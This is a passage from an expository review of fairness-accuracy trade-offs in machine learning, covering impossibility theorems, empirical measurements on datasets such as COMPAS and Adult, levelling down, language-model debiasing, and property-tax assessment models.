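If 64% of a group has the outcome and a rule selects 50% of the group, the rule must be wrong about at least 14% of the group. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. When two groups have the same selection rate, their error rates must therefore add up to at least the difference between their base rates. If the selection rates differ by g, this minimum falls by g.

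For the invented population the limit is 25 points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 12.5% or more. But the unconstrained rule already has error rates of 24% and 25%, which add up to 49. The theorem limits the errors themselves, not the extra errors caused by the requirement, and here it leaves open whether there are any extra errors at all. (There are. The rule with equal selection rates has errors of 32% and 25%.)

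It is more informative about good predictors. Suppose the bank learned exactly who would repay. It could then make no mistakes, but with equal selection rates its two error rates would have to add up to at least 25 points, so accuracy would be at most 87.5%. The accuracy lost to independence would grow from 4 points to 12.5. Separation would not reduce accuracy, since a perfect predictor satisfies it.

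Zhao and Gordon's limit also gives both groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. If one group is a small minority, overall accuracy can stay high even when nearly all the errors fall on that group.

### When equal opportunity leaves nothing to gain

A trivial classifier predicts the more common outcome for everyone, so its accuracy is the share of people with that outcome. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) show in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that in some populations, no classifier with equal true positive rates across groups is more accurate than this, even if it can use group membership and randomize its predictions.

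One of their examples amounts to the following 800 people.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Lower true probability | 300 people at 0.45 | 200 people at 0.75 |
| Higher true probability | 100 people at 0.75 | 200 people at 0.80 |

The most accurate rule rejects only the 300 people with a probability of 0.45 and is correct for 68.75% of the population. This gives the first group a much lower true positive rate than the second. To keep the rates equal while rejecting some of these 300, the bank would also have to reject people in the second group, all of whom have a probability of at least 0.75. Those extra rejections would lose more correct decisions than rejecting people at 0.45 would gain, so the most accurate rule with equal true positive rates accepts everyone and is correct for 65% of the population.

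Falling to trivial accuracy loses only 3.75 points here, because the unconstrained rule was not much better than trivial. Pinzón and colleagues prove that such populations exist for any set of features with at least two possible values, but not that they are common. They also give a sufficient condition for equal opportunity and non-trivial accuracy to be compatible. The conflict disappears when the features and group fully determine the outcome, because the perfect predictor has equal true positive rates.

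### The shape of the frontier

A decision-maker may settle for less than exact fairness, so the effect of partial fairness on performance matters too. Benger and Ligett define a separation-performance curve, which gives the most information about the outcome, I(R;Y), that a score can carry at each allowed level of separation violation, I(A;R|Y). They prove that the curve is continuous, never falls as the allowed violation grows, and is concave, meaning that it rises steeply at first and then flattens. Reducing the violation of an unconstrained score therefore loses little information at first, but the loss grows with each further reduction and is greatest just before exact separation.

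Concavity holds because someone who has two scores can mix them by flipping a coin to choose between them and publishing the result of the flip along with the chosen score. The mixture's violation is then the average of the two scores' violations, and its information is the average of their information.

In the invented population, the true-probability score violates separation by 0.105 bits and carries 0.253 bits of information about the outcome. If a score can use the group, the best one with no violation carries 0.086 bits less. Halving the violation therefore reduces the information by at most 0.043 bits. Benger and Ligett's predictors use only the features, and for them the curve starts at zero in this population, because only a score unrelated to the features satisfies separation exactly.

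*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) extends the analysis to predictors that use group membership and to continuous variables. If only deterministic predictors are allowed, the frontier can have jumps and dents. Randomly mixing at most two of these predictors fills them in, exactly or to any desired precision. An applicant's treatment would then depend on chance, which may be hard to defend publicly.

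Xu also starts from a simple equation:

I(R;Y) + I(R;A|Y) = I(R;Y,A)

The first term on the left measures the score's usefulness, and the second measures how much the score violates separation. An increase in one doesn't have to reduce the other, because the right side is not fixed and each term on the left has its own upper limit. Xu notes that in full generality the equation implies no strict trade-off.

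A strict trade-off follows under two further conditions. The features must be independent of the group given the outcome, so that they satisfy separation themselves, and every outcome must be possible in both groups (this second condition is slightly more technical for continuous variables). Xu proves that no score with exact separation can then be more informative than the best score that ignores the group.

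Requiring equal error rates across groups can make a model less accurate. Suppose a medical test is right for 80% of people with a disease and 80% of people without it, in both of two equally large groups. Half of the first group has the disease, but only 10% of the second group does. Following the test gives both groups the same error rates and an accuracy of 80%. In the second group, however, even people who test positive have only a 31% chance of having the disease, so a doctor who takes group into account would be right more often by diagnosing nobody there. Doing so while still following the test in the first group raises overall accuracy to 85%, but it misses every sick person in the second group.

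The condition on the features is strong, and Xu adopts it partly to simplify the analysis. The invented population doesn't meet it, because even among people with the outcome, members of group a tend to have better features. In that population, separation reduces accuracy even though group membership adds no predictive information.

### Equal error rates by making one group worse off

Some people ask only that a model be equally accurate for every group. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) gives the standard argument that this too must lower overall accuracy. If the most accurate model makes more errors in one group and nothing can reduce them, the only way to equalise accuracy is to make more errors in the other group.

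The invented population is such a case. At the common threshold, the error rate is 24% in group a and 25% in group b, and no rule can lower either. The bank can equalise the two rates by rejecting five people at 0.6 in group a, but this lowers overall accuracy by half a percentage point, to 75%, without improving classification for anyone in group b.

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves a general version of this result for any non-negative loss, including losses used in ranking or text generation. If two groups have the same average loss, the overall average loss is at least the lowest achievable for the harder group. Here the error rate must be at least 25%, and the bank's rule achieves exactly 25%.

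Whether a designer should ever want such a rule depends on their values, and Liang and colleagues include designers who would accept higher errors for a smaller gap. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) summarises their theorem as giving the frontier one of two shapes, depending on whether the inputs are group-balanced. Inputs are group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under the algorithm that is best for it. The frontier then contains only rules where neither group's error can be reduced without raising the other's. If one group has the lower error even under the algorithm that is best for the other, the frontier extends to the rule with the smallest gap. Part of it can then consist of rules that are worse for at least one group, and better for neither, than another available rule.

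### When a criterion costs no accuracy

The proof for log loss doesn't carry over to accuracy. For example, a population could have two equally large groups, with a true probability of 0.9 for everyone in the first and 0.6 for everyone in the second. The most accurate rule accepts everybody and is right 75% of the time. The groups have equal selection rates and equal false positive and false negative rates, so the rule satisfies independence and separation without losing accuracy. It doesn't satisfy sufficiency, because accepting is correct for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second.

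In this population, the best score that satisfies independence gives everyone 0.75, which loses 0.091 bits, so the theorem is correct about the loss. But moving a score from 0.9 or 0.6 to 0.75 changes nobody's decision, so Tang and colleagues' conclusion is false if "accuracy" means the share of correct decisions.

Even a rule that doesn't accept everybody can equalize selection rates without losing accuracy. Suppose half the people in group a each have a 0.9 probability of a positive outcome and the other half 0.4, while in group b the probabilities are 0.6 for half and 0.1 for the rest. The base rates are 65% and 35%, yet the most accurate rule, which accepts everyone above 0.5, accepts half of each group. Requiring equal selection rates doesn't reduce accuracy here because the same share of each group happens to lie above the threshold. A different threshold could easily make the selection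 rates unequal.

Even the proof for log loss does not always apply to equal opportunity. For example, suppose a score takes only two values, 0 and 0.8, and these are the true probabilities of the outcome. In group a, 80% of people score 0.8, and in group b 40% do. The base rates are then 64% and 32%, but everyone with the outcome scores 0.8 in both groups. The score therefore satisfies sufficiency and gives equal true positive rates, although it doesn't predict perfectly.

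### Equal base rates and unseen groups

When base rates are equal, the criteria are compatible, but satisfying them can still reduce accuracy. Suppose half of group a has a 0.9 probability of a positive outcome and half has 0.1, while half of group b has 0.6 and half has 0.4. Both base rates are 50%. At a threshold of 0.5, the true positive rate is 90% in group a and 60% in group b. The data don't allow better predictions for group b, so equalizing error rates requires worse predictions for group a. Accuracy falls from 75% to 60%, a larger loss than under any group-aware rule in the first invented population.

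Under log loss or squared loss, only the Bayes-optimal score achieves the lowest possible loss, so enforcing a fairness criterion raises the loss whenever that score violates it. This is true of every criterion that rules out sufficiency, but it can also be true of a criterion that is compatible with sufficiency, such as separation in this example.

The argument also assumes that the unconstrained model can use the group, which many models can't. In the earlier example where everyone has the same features, a model without access to the group does best by giving everyone 0.5. That score satisfies independence and separation, so the two criteria that were supposed to reduce accuracy don't reduce it here. The model can't satisfy sufficiency, however. In the less extreme example of the medical test, if the doctor can't see the group, the best use of the test already has equal error rates.

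### Outcomes with more than two values

In Benger and Ligett's example of three coin flips, the number of heads satisfies both separation and sufficiency. The example can be adapted into a case where requiring separation does not reduce accuracy. Suppose the number of heads is the only feature the model observes. Knowing the group as well would not improve its forecast of the exact sequence, so the best forecast depends only on the number of heads and therefore satisfies separation.

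Benger and Ligett explain that both criteria can hold only if the prediction carries as much information about the group as the outcome does. With two outcomes and unequal base rates, only a prediction that identifies the outcome can do this. But with eight possible sequences, a prediction can keep all the information about the group and still leave some sequences indistinguishable.

The same can be true of outcomes measured on a numerical scale, such as income or the length of a hospital stay. Elzayn and Goldin construct imperfect numerical predictions that are calibrated within each group and equal on average across groups for people with the same outcome, even though the groups' average outcomes differ. They also find conditions under which the conflict returns. The necessity claim is therefore safest for yes-or-no outcomes, which most of the public disputes are about.

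### Models that fall short of the optimum

The proof compares a fair score with the Bayes-optimal one, which no real developer has. In the invented population, the score that assigns everyone their group's base rate carries 0.046 bits of information about the outcome, while the best score that satisfies separation carries 0.168 bits. A developer who replaced the first with the second would remove the separation gap and predict much better. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* cites cases where researchers improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or correcting for bias in their existing data.

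Than argues that much unfairness arises before anyone imposes a constraint, because the data include too few cases from a small group or the class of models can't represent the pattern that holds in one group.

The theorem about limited data rules out learners that always achieve negligible error outside a group, but it doesn't show that error rates inside and outside the group must differ. Disparity here is the ratio of the error rate outside the group to the error rate within it, with a minimum value for the denominator. For every learner, there is a perfectly predictable population where the expected ratio is at least 1/4. But two groups with equal error rates above the minimum have a ratio of 1, which also satisfies the bound.

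## How large is the cost when it is measured?

Researchers measure how much accuracy is lost to a fairness criterion by training a model without it and comparing that model with the most accurate one they can find that meets it. They cannot be sure they have found the best possible fair model, because the true probabilities in real data are unknown. If the unconstrained model is close to the best possible, the measured difference is an upper limit on the true loss of accuracy, and it can be far above the true loss when the method for finding fair models is poor.

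### One dataset, several methods

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, tested eight established methods for reducing disparities on three datasets. They averaged each method's results over four kinds of model and three random splits of the data. Half of the methods are enough to show the pattern on the Adult income data, with men and women as the groups:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Average gap in error rates |
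|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84.9% | 18.1 points | 8.6 points |
| Weaken correlations with sex in the training data | 84.5% | 13.3 points | 3.7 points |
| Train against a second model that tries to guess sex | 84.1% | 4.8 points | 11.7 points |
| Alter the final decisions to equalise error rates | 82.6% | 10.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Change decisions about people near the threshold | 77.6% | 3.6 points | 11.8 points |

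Two methods brought the gap in selection rates below five points. One lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and the other by 7.3. Someone who had tried only the second would have overestimated the accuracy loss needed for near-equal selection rates by a factor of about nine. Both methods also widened the gap in error rates, as we might expect, because equal selection rates and equal error rates conflict when base rates differ.

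A method that does badly on one dataset can do well on another. On the COMPAS data, changing decisions near the threshold reduced the average gap in error rates between racial groups from 25.7 to 4.8 percentage points and lowered accuracy only from 64.6% to 63.8%. Researchers therefore need to try several methods on each dataset before they can conclude much about how much accuracy is lost.

### How strict is the requirement?

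The loss of accuracy also depends on the size of the gap allowed. Xu's theory of the separation frontier predicts that the last reductions in a violation reduce accuracy the most. Xu also traced frontiers on real data, comparing a new training penalty on I(R;A|Y) with several older methods. For each allowed gap, the table gives the accuracy of the best method's yes-or-no decisions. The gap is again the average of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates.

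| Dataset and groups | Gap of at most 5 points: worst method | Gap of at most 5 points: best method | At most 2 points: best method | At most 1 point: best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | 39.9% | 79.2% | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| COMPAS, Black and White defendants | 49.9% | 57.9% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| CelebA (is the person smiling?), men and women | 65.1% | 84.3% | 66.4% | 64.3% |

Most of this fall in accuracy must be due to the methods rather than to exact separation itself. About 76% of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, so a rule that predicts "no" for everyone is right about 76% of the time, and it has identical error rates for men and women. The highest accuracy possible under exact separation is therefore at least about 76%, yet the best methods scored 75.1% and 74.6%. On COMPAS, the simple method that Li and colleagues tested met the five-point tolerance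 with an accuracy of 63.8%, about six points above the best result in Xu's table, although the two studies used somewhat differently prepared data.

On the Adult dataset, an ordinary neural network trained without gender met the looser tolerance with no fairness method. Its gap was 3.6 points and its accuracy was 79.0%, almost the same as the best constrained model's.

The loss in performance can nearly disappear when performance is measured differently. Xu also reports how well the scores rank people, measured as the probability that someone with the outcome scores higher than someone without it. The fairness constraint on scores requires people with the same outcome to have similar average scores in both groups. On COMPAS, tightening the tolerance from five points to one reduced the best ranking performance only from 70.3% to 69.7%. But compressing everyone's score towards 0.5 also shrinks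 the gap between groups, without changing the ranking. Something like this seems to have happened on CelebA. At the one-point tolerance, one model ranked smiling faces above the others 89% of the time, but random decisions that used its scores as probabilities were right only 54% of the time.

Xu's hardest task was predicting which of 20 occupations a person has, using American Community Survey data with nine racial groups. Tightening the permitted fairness violation from 0.010 to 0.005 lowered the best accuracy from 8.9% to 8.7%. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the models had little accuracy to lose.

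### Bail decisions in Broward County

An influential early estimate came from the data behind the COMPAS dispute. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, asked how much public safety a court would give up by making its detention decisions fair. They defined the benefit of a decision rule as

violent crimes prevented − c × number of people detained

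where c is the cost of one detention, measured in crimes. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule is again a single threshold, c, on the probability of committing a violent crime.

They compared this rule with the best rules under three requirements: equal detention rates, equal detention rates among defendants who are alike in a few legitimate respects such as prior convictions, and equal false positive rates. Under equal detention rates or equal false positive rates, each race again gets its own threshold. Suppose, as in one of their illustrations, that a court detains White defendants above a risk of 10% and Black defendants above 20%. It would detain a White defendant with a risk of 11% and release a Black defendant with a risk of 19%. Swapping those two decisions would prevent 0.08 violent crimes on average without detaining more people.

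Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that, with 30% of defendants detained, meeting the fairness requirements could substantially reduce public safety. They also found that maximising safety alone could produce stark racial disparities. In their estimates, they treat recorded offences as an accurate measure of offending, which critics of such data dispute.

How large a loss like this looks depends partly on the units. Suppose a court releases 7,000 of 10,000 defendants, and 500 of those released commit a violent crime. If a fairness requirement raises that number to 540 without changing how many people the court detains, violent crime by released defendants rises by 8%. Accuracy falls by only 0.8 points, because the court makes 80 more wrong decisions out of 10,000 (40 mistaken releases and 40 mistaken detentions). A table of accuracies would make the change look trivial, even though 40 more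 released defendants commit violent crimes.

### Programmes with a limited number of places

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, were much more optimistic. They studied four settings in which an organisation can help or inspect only a limited number of cases. Three came from work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from a charity.

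| Setting | Cases the model should find | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people likely to be jailed again within a year | White and non-White people |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Buildings likely to have serious safety violations | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| Support for students in El Salvador | 10,000 students likely to drop out | Students who are old for their grade, and others |
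| School projects on the DonorsChoose website | 1,000 projects likely to go unfunded | Poorer and less poor schools |

They measured performance by precision, which also determines how many decisions are wrong when the number of places is fixed. For fairness they used equal true positive rates, so that people who need help are equally likely to get it whichever group they are in. This seems a sensible choice for a programme that offers a benefit. For a punishment such as detention, they would worry more about false positives.

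The researchers trained models on past data, used a later period to choose a model and a threshold for each group, and measured the results on a still later period. This resembles real use, and it matters because thresholds that equalise the groups in one year may not do so in the next.

Before the adjustment, every model had disparities between groups. In Johnson County the true positive rate was 50% higher for White people, and among students in El Salvador the disparity was as large as 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced these disparities, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.47 to 0.84). In a first experiment with many models for Johnson County, precision fell by an average of 0.06 points.

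A high p-value alone wouldn't show that the cost was zero, since each setting had only a few time periods to compare. The size of the changes is better evidence. In Johnson County, where 500 people are selected, a one-point loss would mean reaching five fewer people who need help.

Running the same adjustment on the invented population of 200 people shows why the loss was so small. Suppose the bank has exactly 120 loans to give. Equalising the true positive rates then moves about 17 loans from people in group a with a probability of 0.6 to people in group b with a probability of 0.2, because group b has nobody in between. Precision falls from 72.5% to 66.9%. A real programme with thousands of candidates will usually have people close to the threshold in every group, which keeps the loss small, as it did for equal precision.

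Both this study and the bail study used a separate threshold for each group, so a difference in method doesn't explain why one found a substantial loss and the other a negligible one. They tested different criteria, studied different populations and reported the loss in different units.

### Is special training necessary?

Most papers that propose a way to build fairness into training report that it beats earlier methods. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this claim with more than 11,000 models on 11 prediction tasks from six datasets. They took the most accurate model for each task, trained it with no further fairness requirement, and adjusted its decisions separately for each group. In every case, this simple procedure could achieve any of the best available combinations of accuracy and equal error rates.

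They also corrected two flaws in earlier comparisons. Some studies had compared fairness methods that started from different underlying models, so a method could look good only because its starting model was better. Others had compared methods that enforced different levels of fairness, which favors the method that enforced the least.

In Li and colleagues' tests on Adult, altering the final decisions lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while weakening correlations in the data lost only 0.4. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but it doesn't show that special training is better. Their procedure for altering decisions changed the yes-or-no labels, whereas a threshold on the score can pick out the people about whom the model is least certain. They also averaged over four kinds of model instead of starting from the most accurate, and the two methods ended with somewhat different gaps.

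If Cruz and Hardt are right, a developer who wants equal error rates can first build the most accurate model possible and decide later how much accuracy to give up. The developer must know each person's group when making a decision about them. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Lin and Booth (2026) propose a method for data that doesn't include the group. It estimates group membership from related features and removes its influence on the other features. They report large reductions in disparity with a modest loss of accuracy on Adult, COMPAS and a medical dataset.

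### A loss of sixteen points, or of one

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, September 2026) shows how easily a measured cost can include something else. Narla applied a standard tool for setting group-specific thresholds to eight prediction tasks, in areas including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The tasks drew on seven independent data sources, since two used the same data on law students.

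For the law student data, the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam while keeping selection rates equal across racial groups. Narla tried logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting. A random forest averages many decision trees grown separately, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors.

| Model | Gap in selection rates before | Gap after | Accuracy lost |
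|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 34.2 points | 1.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Logistic regression | 32.9 points | 1.0 points | 14.8 points |
| Random forest | 33.6 points | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |

All three models cut the gap by 96% to 97%, but gradient boosting lost about sixteen times as much accuracy as the random forest. Narla treats the random forest as a counterexample to the idea that a large gain in fairness must greatly reduce accuracy.

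The larger losses also arose because the original models were built to maximise overall accuracy, while the tool set thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of passes and the share of failures that a model predicts correctly. Suppose 900 of 1,000 students pass. Predicting a pass for everyone is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. A rule that is right about 75% of those who pass and 75% of those who fail has an overall accuracy and a balanced accuracy of 75%. Switching from the first rule to the second lowers overall accuracy by 15 points, even if there is only one group.

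Narla acknowledges that the reported accuracy losses mix the two changes. Separating them would require a model that maximises balanced accuracy without a fairness requirement, which the study doesn't include. But about nine in ten students in this dataset pass, so predicting a pass for everyone would give equal selection rates and an accuracy of about 90%. The best unconstrained model reached 91.3%. Requiring equal selection rates therefore needs to lower accuracy by only a point or two on this dataset, and most of the 15.9-point loss must come from the new objective.

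On the COMPAS data and on Folktables, a set of census records that many researchers now use in place of Adult, no model lost more than 3.5 points of accuracy. One COMPAS model even gained slightly. But these models didn't reach parity. Narla measures the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest selection rates, and the COMPAS test set had only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a handful of people could determine the result. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 test cases gives a more stable picture:

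| Data | Gap in selection rates before, three models | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 20 to 39 points | 16 to 20 points |
| Folktables | 28 to 30 points | 8 to 18 points |

The 3.5 points are therefore the largest loss of accuracy in any model that became partially fairer, and full parity might require a larger loss. Elsewhere, models sometimes became both less accurate and less fair. A random forest that predicted students' results in mathematics lost 7.6 points of accuracy while its gap between the sexes grew from 23.5 to 36.3 points. The tool had chosen the thresholds on the same cases that the forest had nearly memorized. When Narla chose them on cases the forest hadn't seen, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

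### Who pays?

An average loss of accuracy doesn't show for whom the predictions got worse. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many fairness methods achieve equality by "levelling down", either bringing the better-served group down to the level of the worst-served one or making every group worse off. This happens because the usual criteria measure only differences between groups. A model that misses 30% of cancers in both groups satisfies equal opportunity, and so does one that misses 10% in both.

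In the invented population, the most accurate rule with equal true positive rates levels down. Without a fairness requirement, the bank accepts 94% of the people in group a who would repay and 69% of those in group b. The rule lowers group a's rate to 69% by rejecting about 16 more people who would have repaid, and changes nothing for group b. The bank could instead raise group b's rate to 94% by accepting about 48 of its members who have a 0.2 probability of repaying, but accuracy would then be about 61% instead of 72.9%. A procedure that closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy will therefore level down.

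In Narla's results for the lending company Lending Club, a gradient boosting model at first flagged people in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After the adjustment, the ratio was 0.97, but the model flagged about 40% of borrowers in every income group, compared with less than 4% before, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. If a lender refused everyone the model flagged, it would turn away many more poor applicants than before. The change to balanced accuracy probably caused much of the increase in flagging, so the example is better evidence against judging a model by its ratio alone than against equal selection rates.

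Mittelstadt and colleagues object that researchers rarely do the measurement and analysis that would justify levelling down, though they don't claim it is always wrong. They propose starting from the harms people suffer and asking how to reduce them for the worse-off group, instead of treating equality between groups as the whole aim.

The objection is weaker when the number of places is fixed. In the version with 120 loans, equalising the true positive rates brings both groups to about 78%. Group a loses 17 loans and group b gains 17, so the adjustment helps the group that was worse off. The programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied work in the same way. Someone who cares most about equality might also accept some levelling down where a large gap would itself do damage, for instance by making people distrust a court. But anyone who makes that argument should be able to say how many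 people in each group would be worse off, which can't be worked out from a single accuracy figure.

### Language models

With language models, "debiasing" usually means reducing how often a model relies on stereotypes when it answers test questions. Researchers then check whether this harms general abilities such as arithmetic. These tests don't involve the base rates or group error rates in the theorems, so they measure a different trade-off. Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, cite earlier studies in which debiasing damaged language models' other abilities, but found that it needn't do so. They fine-tuned LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its average bias score fell from 0.171 to 0.030, where 1 would mean always following the stereotype, with no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, following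 instructions or school mathematics. However, the bias scores of all the models they tested varied by more than 40% with the settings used to generate text, so a result from one setting may not hold for another.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Debias* that the effect on accuracy also depends on the method. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to notice and correct stereotypes in its own reasoning, and its score on school mathematics went from 87.2% to 87.6%. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to correct itself without such training lowered its score on the same test from 81.8% to 67.2%. Its score on a leading test of stereotyping also got worse, falling from 69.8% to 50.2%.

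Language models can make the same predictions about people as ordinary models, and the same measures apply. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to predict credit card defaults without any examples in the prompt, it was right 77.9% of the time. Its accuracy averaged 66.9% across eight ways of choosing examples, most of which were meant to make it fairer. But randomly chosen examples lowered its accuracy to 64.4%, so trying to make the model fairer probably didn't cause the drop.

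## Can a model become fairer and more accurate at once?

A model can become both fairer and more accurate unless it is already on the Pareto frontier, where any gain in fairness reduces accuracy. Studies that measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer usually start from one that researchers have already tuned to predict well, but many models in everyday use are much cruder.

In the invented population of 200 people, suppose the bank's model misjudges the 30 people in group b who have a 0.6 probability of repaying and rejects them all, while accepting the 40 people in group a with the same probability. Its accuracy is 72.5%, and it accepts 80% of group a but only 10% of group b. Correcting the mistake raises accuracy to 75.5% and narrows the gap in selection rates from 70 to 40 percentage points. The model is then on the frontier, so narrowing the gap further lowers accuracy.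 The smallest loss comes from rejecting people in group a who have a 0.6 probability of repaying, which lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points for each point the gap narrows.

A model can also fall short of the frontier because it ignores group membership. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) describes a hypothetical firm that predicts job performance from the number of elective computer science courses an applicant took. This number predicts performance well in the majority group but tells the firm almost nothing in the minority group, where many able students avoided those courses because they felt alienated. A model that ignores group membership gives the courses too much weight for minority applicants and rejects many strong candidates. Using group membership would improve accuracy and, by many measures, fairness, although American law may forbid it.

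Developers can also collect more data on a poorly served group, measure better features, use a richer class of models, or look for a different model that is equally accurate. Which of these helps depends on why the model makes more errors in one group.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error rate into three parts:

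| Part | Where it comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The features don't determine the outcome | Better features |
| Bias | The class of models can't represent the pattern in the group | A richer model |
| Variance | The model depends on which cases happened to be in the training data | More cases |

"Bias" here is a statistical term for systematic error and doesn't imply prejudice. The gap in error rates between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. These differences can have opposite signs, so removing one of them may widen the gap.

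Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between the groups, no model can have equal expected error rates unless it is given more information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model. They argue that most fairness methods add bias or variance, which makes sense only if the model is already close to the best possible and no other variables can be measured.

They illustrated the idea on three datasets, leaving the group attribute out of the models. On the Adult income data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. They extrapolated that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. Much of the remaining gap seemed to be noise. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the women with high incomes but only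 16% of the men, so more detailed job categories might help.

The second task was to predict deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Error rates among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which suggested where to look for better features. The third task was to predict book ratings from reviews, and the squared error was 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors. The trend suggested that more reviews of books by women could close this gap entirely. But these are forecasts from fitted curves, and Chen and colleagues didn't collect the extra data or features to test them.

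Better features can also widen a gap. Suppose a new feature splits the 30 people at 0.6 in group b of the invented population into 15 at 0.9 and 15 at 0.3. Overall accuracy rises from 75.5% to 78.5%. But the bank now rejects the 15 people at 0.3, so the gap in selection rates grows from 40 to 55 points. The gap in error rates also grows, from 1 point to 5, and group a now has the higher error rate.

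### Twenty-six million house sales

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey, Berry, Goldin and Ho, May 2026) tested whether accuracy and fairness improve together in American property taxes. County assessors estimate what each home would sell for, and owners pay tax in proportion to the estimate. Assessors often know little about a home beyond its size, age and other basic facts, so their estimates tend towards the local average. These estimates overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, which makes the tax regressive, meaning that owners of cheaper homes pay a larger share of their home's value.

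The study covers 26 million sales of single-family homes between 2018 and 2023, in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties. It uses the sale price as the true value. Its main measure of accuracy is the average percentage error of the assessments, and it uses three measures of regressivity. Suppose an assessor values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000. The average error is 15%. With a tax rate of 1%, the first owner pays 1.2% of the home's value and the second pays 0.9%.

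| Measure of regressivity | How it works | Sign of regressivity | The two homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-related differential | Average ratio of assessment to price, divided by total assessments over total prices | Above 1.03 | 1.11 |
| Suits index | Compares cheaper homes' share of total assessments with their share of total prices | Below 0 | −0.04 |
| Log coefficient | Slope of the log ratio of assessment to price against the log price | Below 0 | −0.18 |

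The first analysis compared existing assessments across counties. Counties with more accurate assessments also had less regressive ones, though about 98% of counties had regressive assessments as measured by the log coefficient. The correlation between accuracy and regressivity could have many causes, so Smith and colleagues also built their own models.

The second analysis compared two simple linear models in each of 2,059 counties. One used three features of each home, such as its floor area or year of construction, and the other used up to twelve more. Both were tested on the most recent year of sales. Accuracy and fairness both changed by a statistically significant amount in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of these. The finding that the two gains coincide more than 99% of the time is based on those 908 counties. In the other 1,151, at least one of the changes wasn't statistically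 significant.

The third analysis started from the assessments that counties actually use, because a three-feature model is easy to improve on. Smith and colleagues trained random forests to predict sale prices from the existing assessment and the date of sale, then added Census data on the neighbourhood, such as income, education and unemployment, but not race. They left out the 17 states that cap increases in assessments. Of the 1,619 counties tested, 238 had significant changes in both accuracy and fairness. Both improved in 229 counties, about 14% of those tested, and the other nine had a trade-off. In Franklin County, Ohio, the average error fell by 4.4 percentage points and the price-related differential by 0.016. In Queens, New York, the error fell by 0.9 points, but the differential rose by 0.003.

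The Census data also lowered average assessments in poorer neighbourhoods and in those where more than about 30% of residents are Black. Smith and colleagues had no data on individual owners, so these averages don't show who within a neighbourhood would pay less.

### Why the two gains usually coincide

Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee a fairer tax. Smith and colleagues derive a formula for the log coefficient when accuracy is the mean squared error of the predicted log price:

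fairness of B − fairness of A = ½ × [(variance of B − variance of A) + (squared mean bias of B − squared mean bias of A) − (squared error of B − squared error of A)]

A and B are two models, the variance is the variance of a model's predictions, and the mean bias is the average prediction minus the average log price. The paper's printed formula swaps the two mean-bias terms, which contradicts its derivation. Fairness is the covariance of predicted and actual log prices. Dividing the result by the variance of actual log prices gives the change in the log coefficient. The formula shows that a model can become more accurate and more regressive if its predictions also become much less spread out.

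For example, suppose actual log prices have a variance of 0.25. Model A is right on average at every price but adds random errors with a variance of 0.10. Model B makes no random errors but moves every prediction a fifth of the way towards the average. B's squared error is 0.01, compared with 0.10 for A, but the variance of its predictions is 0.16 instead of 0.35. The formula gives ½ × (−0.19 + 0.09) = −0.05, so the log coefficient falls from 0 to −0.2, and B is regressive, unlike A, even though it is more accurate.

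This can't happen if both models are calibrated, meaning that homes with the same predicted log price have that log price on average. The variance of a calibrated model's predictions rises by exactly as much as its squared error falls. The log coefficient then equals minus the share of the variation in log prices that the model doesn't explain, so any feature that improves the predictions also makes the tax less regressive. The study's main results use a different pair of measures and real models that are only roughly calibrated, but this relationship probably explains much of the 907 out of 908.

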